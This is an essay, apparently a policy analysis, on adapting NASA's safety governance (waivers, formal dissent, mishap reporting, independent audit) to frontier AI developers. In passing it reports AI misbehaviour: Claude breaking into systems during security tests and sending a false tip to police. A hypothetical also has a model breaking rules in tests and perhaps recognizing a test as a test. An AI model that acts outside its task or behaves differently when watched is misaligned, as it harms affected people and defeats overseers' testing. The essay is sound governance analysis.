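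To copy NASA's arrangement, a developer would put an office with no release date to meet in charge of a short list of requirements. The office would need its own computing power as well as money. If it had to ask the product teams for machines to run its tests, it would depend on the teams it was checking, much as the safety staff at Johnson Space Center did in 1989, when their budget came from the projects they checked. Every waiver of a requirement should also expire when the developer trains a new model, because the evidence for the waiver concerned the old model.

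The accord commits each company to "empower" an internal team, but its four layers, as reported, do not give that team a separate budget or the right to hold back a release.

### Outside verification

The Aerospace Corporation judged each Air Force rocket before launch. The auditors under the accord will instead assess whether a company's controls and monitoring work as intended, which does not require them to judge any particular model before its release.

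Government testers come closer to the Air Force's arrangement. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the agreements let the center evaluate models before and after release. But an agreement to test is weaker than the power to refuse a release, and outsiders cannot tell what tests a model has to pass. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House said in August it would not publish its framework for vetting models.

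Aviation offers a more demanding precedent in DO-178C, a standard that requires makers of aircraft software to document it throughout its life so that regulators can audit it (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). The paper argues that such rules helped innovation by making liability more predictable. However, auditors need criteria to audit against. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed federal framework on related grounds, because its third-party audits depend on prerequisites that the framework does not state.

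The accord's dates have the same weakness, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards. An auditor hired that early could help write the standards, but would then be assessing its own work. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* rules this out for engineers on the principle that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work".

Paying the auditor is a harder problem. An auditor that a developer can hire and dismiss faces the same kind of pressure that Thiokol faced with NASA as its customer. The board committee could hire the auditor for a fixed term, or the six companies could pay into a common fund that somebody else uses to hire auditors. Either would cost little compared with training a model, but the companies would have to accept an auditor they had not chosen and could not easily replace.

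### Dissent

In 2006, NASA's dissent process made the administrator respond to two senior officials who objected, but it was much less help to the people who found the Starliner meetings exhausting.

AI developers' staff have some protection if they take a concern to the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 forbids developers from punishing employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, whereas anyone on a NASA team may dissent.

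Protecting employees from punishment for raising concerns also doesn't guarantee them an answer. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security for months before a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the incident. Emails seen by the newspaper reportedly showed executives pressing for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. If the report is right, employees spoke up, but no procedure forced a manager to reply in writing before the tests went ahead.

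NASA's procedure would therefore add safeguards that whistleblower laws do not provide. *NPR 7120.5F*, a later edition of NASA's rules for managing space projects, requires a dissenter to notify at least two levels of management above the original decision, so one manager cannot suppress the objection. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) says that the technical authorities are also supposed to look for people who disagree and help them make their case.

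NASA's standard of evidence for dissent would transfer badly to AI developers. Hyde and his colleagues at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center call the dissent process "data-driven" and expect a dissenter to bring a well-supported argument. Roger Boisjoly could not quantify his worry about cold O-rings, and an engineer who sees a model do something strange will often be unable to do so either. A developer's rules should let engineers dissent on the basis of an unexplained result alone.

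### Mishaps and close calls

Under NASA's rules, an unexpected departure from controlled flight can count as a mishap even if it does no damage. This idea is worth copying at AI developers, although NASA was slow to declare the Starliner flight a mishap.

Laws on reporting AI incidents mostly depend on harm. The California act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It defines these incidents mainly as deaths, injuries, catastrophes, and models deceiving their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. On a plain reading, Claude's break-ins during security tests and its false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably not count. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but also defines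 these by their consequences.

The equivalent of a departure from controlled flight would be a model acting on a real system outside its permitted task. Both the break-ins and the police tip would then have been reportable, however little damage they did. The rule would also need to set a deadline that runs from discovery and require the company to tell the people affected without waiting for the full review. It would not have shortened the 72 days that Anthropic took to notice the tip, which was a failure of monitoring. The accord's monitoring layer could help with that, but as reported, none of its four layers requires a company to disclose an incident to outsiders.

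### A release taken through NASA's steps

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten days. One of its written requirements covers tests in which the model cannot finish a task without breaking a rule. The model may break the rule in no more than 1 run in 200, and the developer must explain every case. In the final test, the model breaks the rule six times in 400 runs. Engineers repeat the test, the model never breaks the rule in another 400 runs, and nobody can explain the difference.

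The release team would like to rely on the second batch, but even taken alone, its 400 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.75 per cent, above the limit of 0.5 per cent. If nothing had changed between the batches, the chance of all six failures landing in the first would be about 1 in 65, so something probably did change. The original test may have been faulty, or the model might have recognized the second test as a test.

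Under *NPR 7120.5F*, the team would need a waiver. Its request would have to give its reasons, evaluate the risk and cite all the relevant material, including the first batch. The team would also tell the next level of management about the request. The office that owns the requirement would decide after getting the agreement of others with a substantial interest, such as the people who run the company's monitoring. The decision would go into a record that later staff could find.

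If some danger to people remained, NASA would also require the technical authorities to concur, the manager to formally accept the risk, and the people exposed to it, or their spokesperson, to consent. A developer has no obvious way to obtain that consent.

Suppose the office grants the waiver, but the engineer who ran the tests still objects. Under NASA's dissent procedure, she and the release manager would set out the dispute in a joint memo, and she could appeal as far as the chief executive. In a company, the board committee would be a better place for the final appeal, since the chief executive is also responsible for revenue.

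NASA lets a manager proceed at risk while an appeal is pending, but a developer should not do the same with a full release. It can never recall a model's weights once it has published them. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers could give a few closely monitored customers access during the appeal, though even a short release can do harm.

None of these steps would explain the six failures, but they would put the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model and record who accepted the risk and why. They would also likely make the company miss its release date, and a developer that never allows such a delay is only completing the paperwork.

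### Where spacecraft and models differ

A technical authority could control waivers to safety requirements at an AI developer, because the developer can write those requirements without knowing why a model might break them. NASA misunderstood for years why foam came off the Shuttle's tank, yet its rule against debris was still a good one. A developer can likewise forbid a model to act outside its task. Engineers can calculate the load at which a tank will burst, but no similar calculation shows what a model will do in a situation it has not met. The developer therefore has no calculated margin and has to rely on tests that may miss the dangerous situation.

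Specialists disagree about how much this matters. Kierans and colleagues describe one group that would transfer controls from other dangerous industries with only minor changes. Another group, represented by Shalaleh Rismani and her colleagues, found that hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices reveal dangers in machine-learning systems, but that developers must add continuous monitoring after deployment. Kierans and colleagues would choose a different method for each kind of harm, which seems most sensible while there is so little evidence.

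A single readiness review is worth less for a model than for a launch, because people use a model for months and in ways its developer did not foresee. A review just before release may also come too late, because companies can use their best models internally for long periods before releasing them, and several of the incidents of 2026 happened during testing or internal work. A developer would also need reviews before the first internal use and before each large extension of what a model is allowed to do. But continuous use makes incident reporting more valuable than it was at NASA, because a developer can restrict a model within hours of learning of a fault, while the Shuttle's engineers had to wait months for another flight.

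Astronauts volunteer and know more about the danger than almost anyone, whereas the people whose systems Claude broke into had not agreed to any risk. A developer therefore has less right than NASA to gamble on an unexplained fault, which strengthens the lesson about the burden of proof. Developers can answer that nobody asks every pedestrian to consent to cars, and that withholding a useful model also deprives the public of its benefits. Both points are fair, but the public consents to cars indirectly, through governments that set safety standards and can ban a vehicle. A voluntary accord and an unpublished vetting framework are poor substitutes for that.

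Finally, NASA is a public agency, while AI developers are competing companies. Presidential commissions and inspectors general could question NASA's staff and publish what they found, but most of what outsiders know about developers comes from the developers themselves. A company that delays a release may lose customers to a rival that does not. These differences make NASA's safeguards harder for developers to adopt voluntarily, but they also make outside checks more necessary. Being a public agency did not make NASA candid, however, and the public went seventeen months without seeing a photograph of Orion's heat shield.

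Competition could even help if the same rules bind everyone, because no company would then lose ground by obeying them. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and they accept in the text that governments may eventually turn its terms into law. Courts could act sooner. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case over a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs did not carry one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. They argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight because American courts consider what was reasonable as well as what was common. A court could therefore treat the accord's terms as evidence of what a careful developer would do, even though the White House cannot enforce them.
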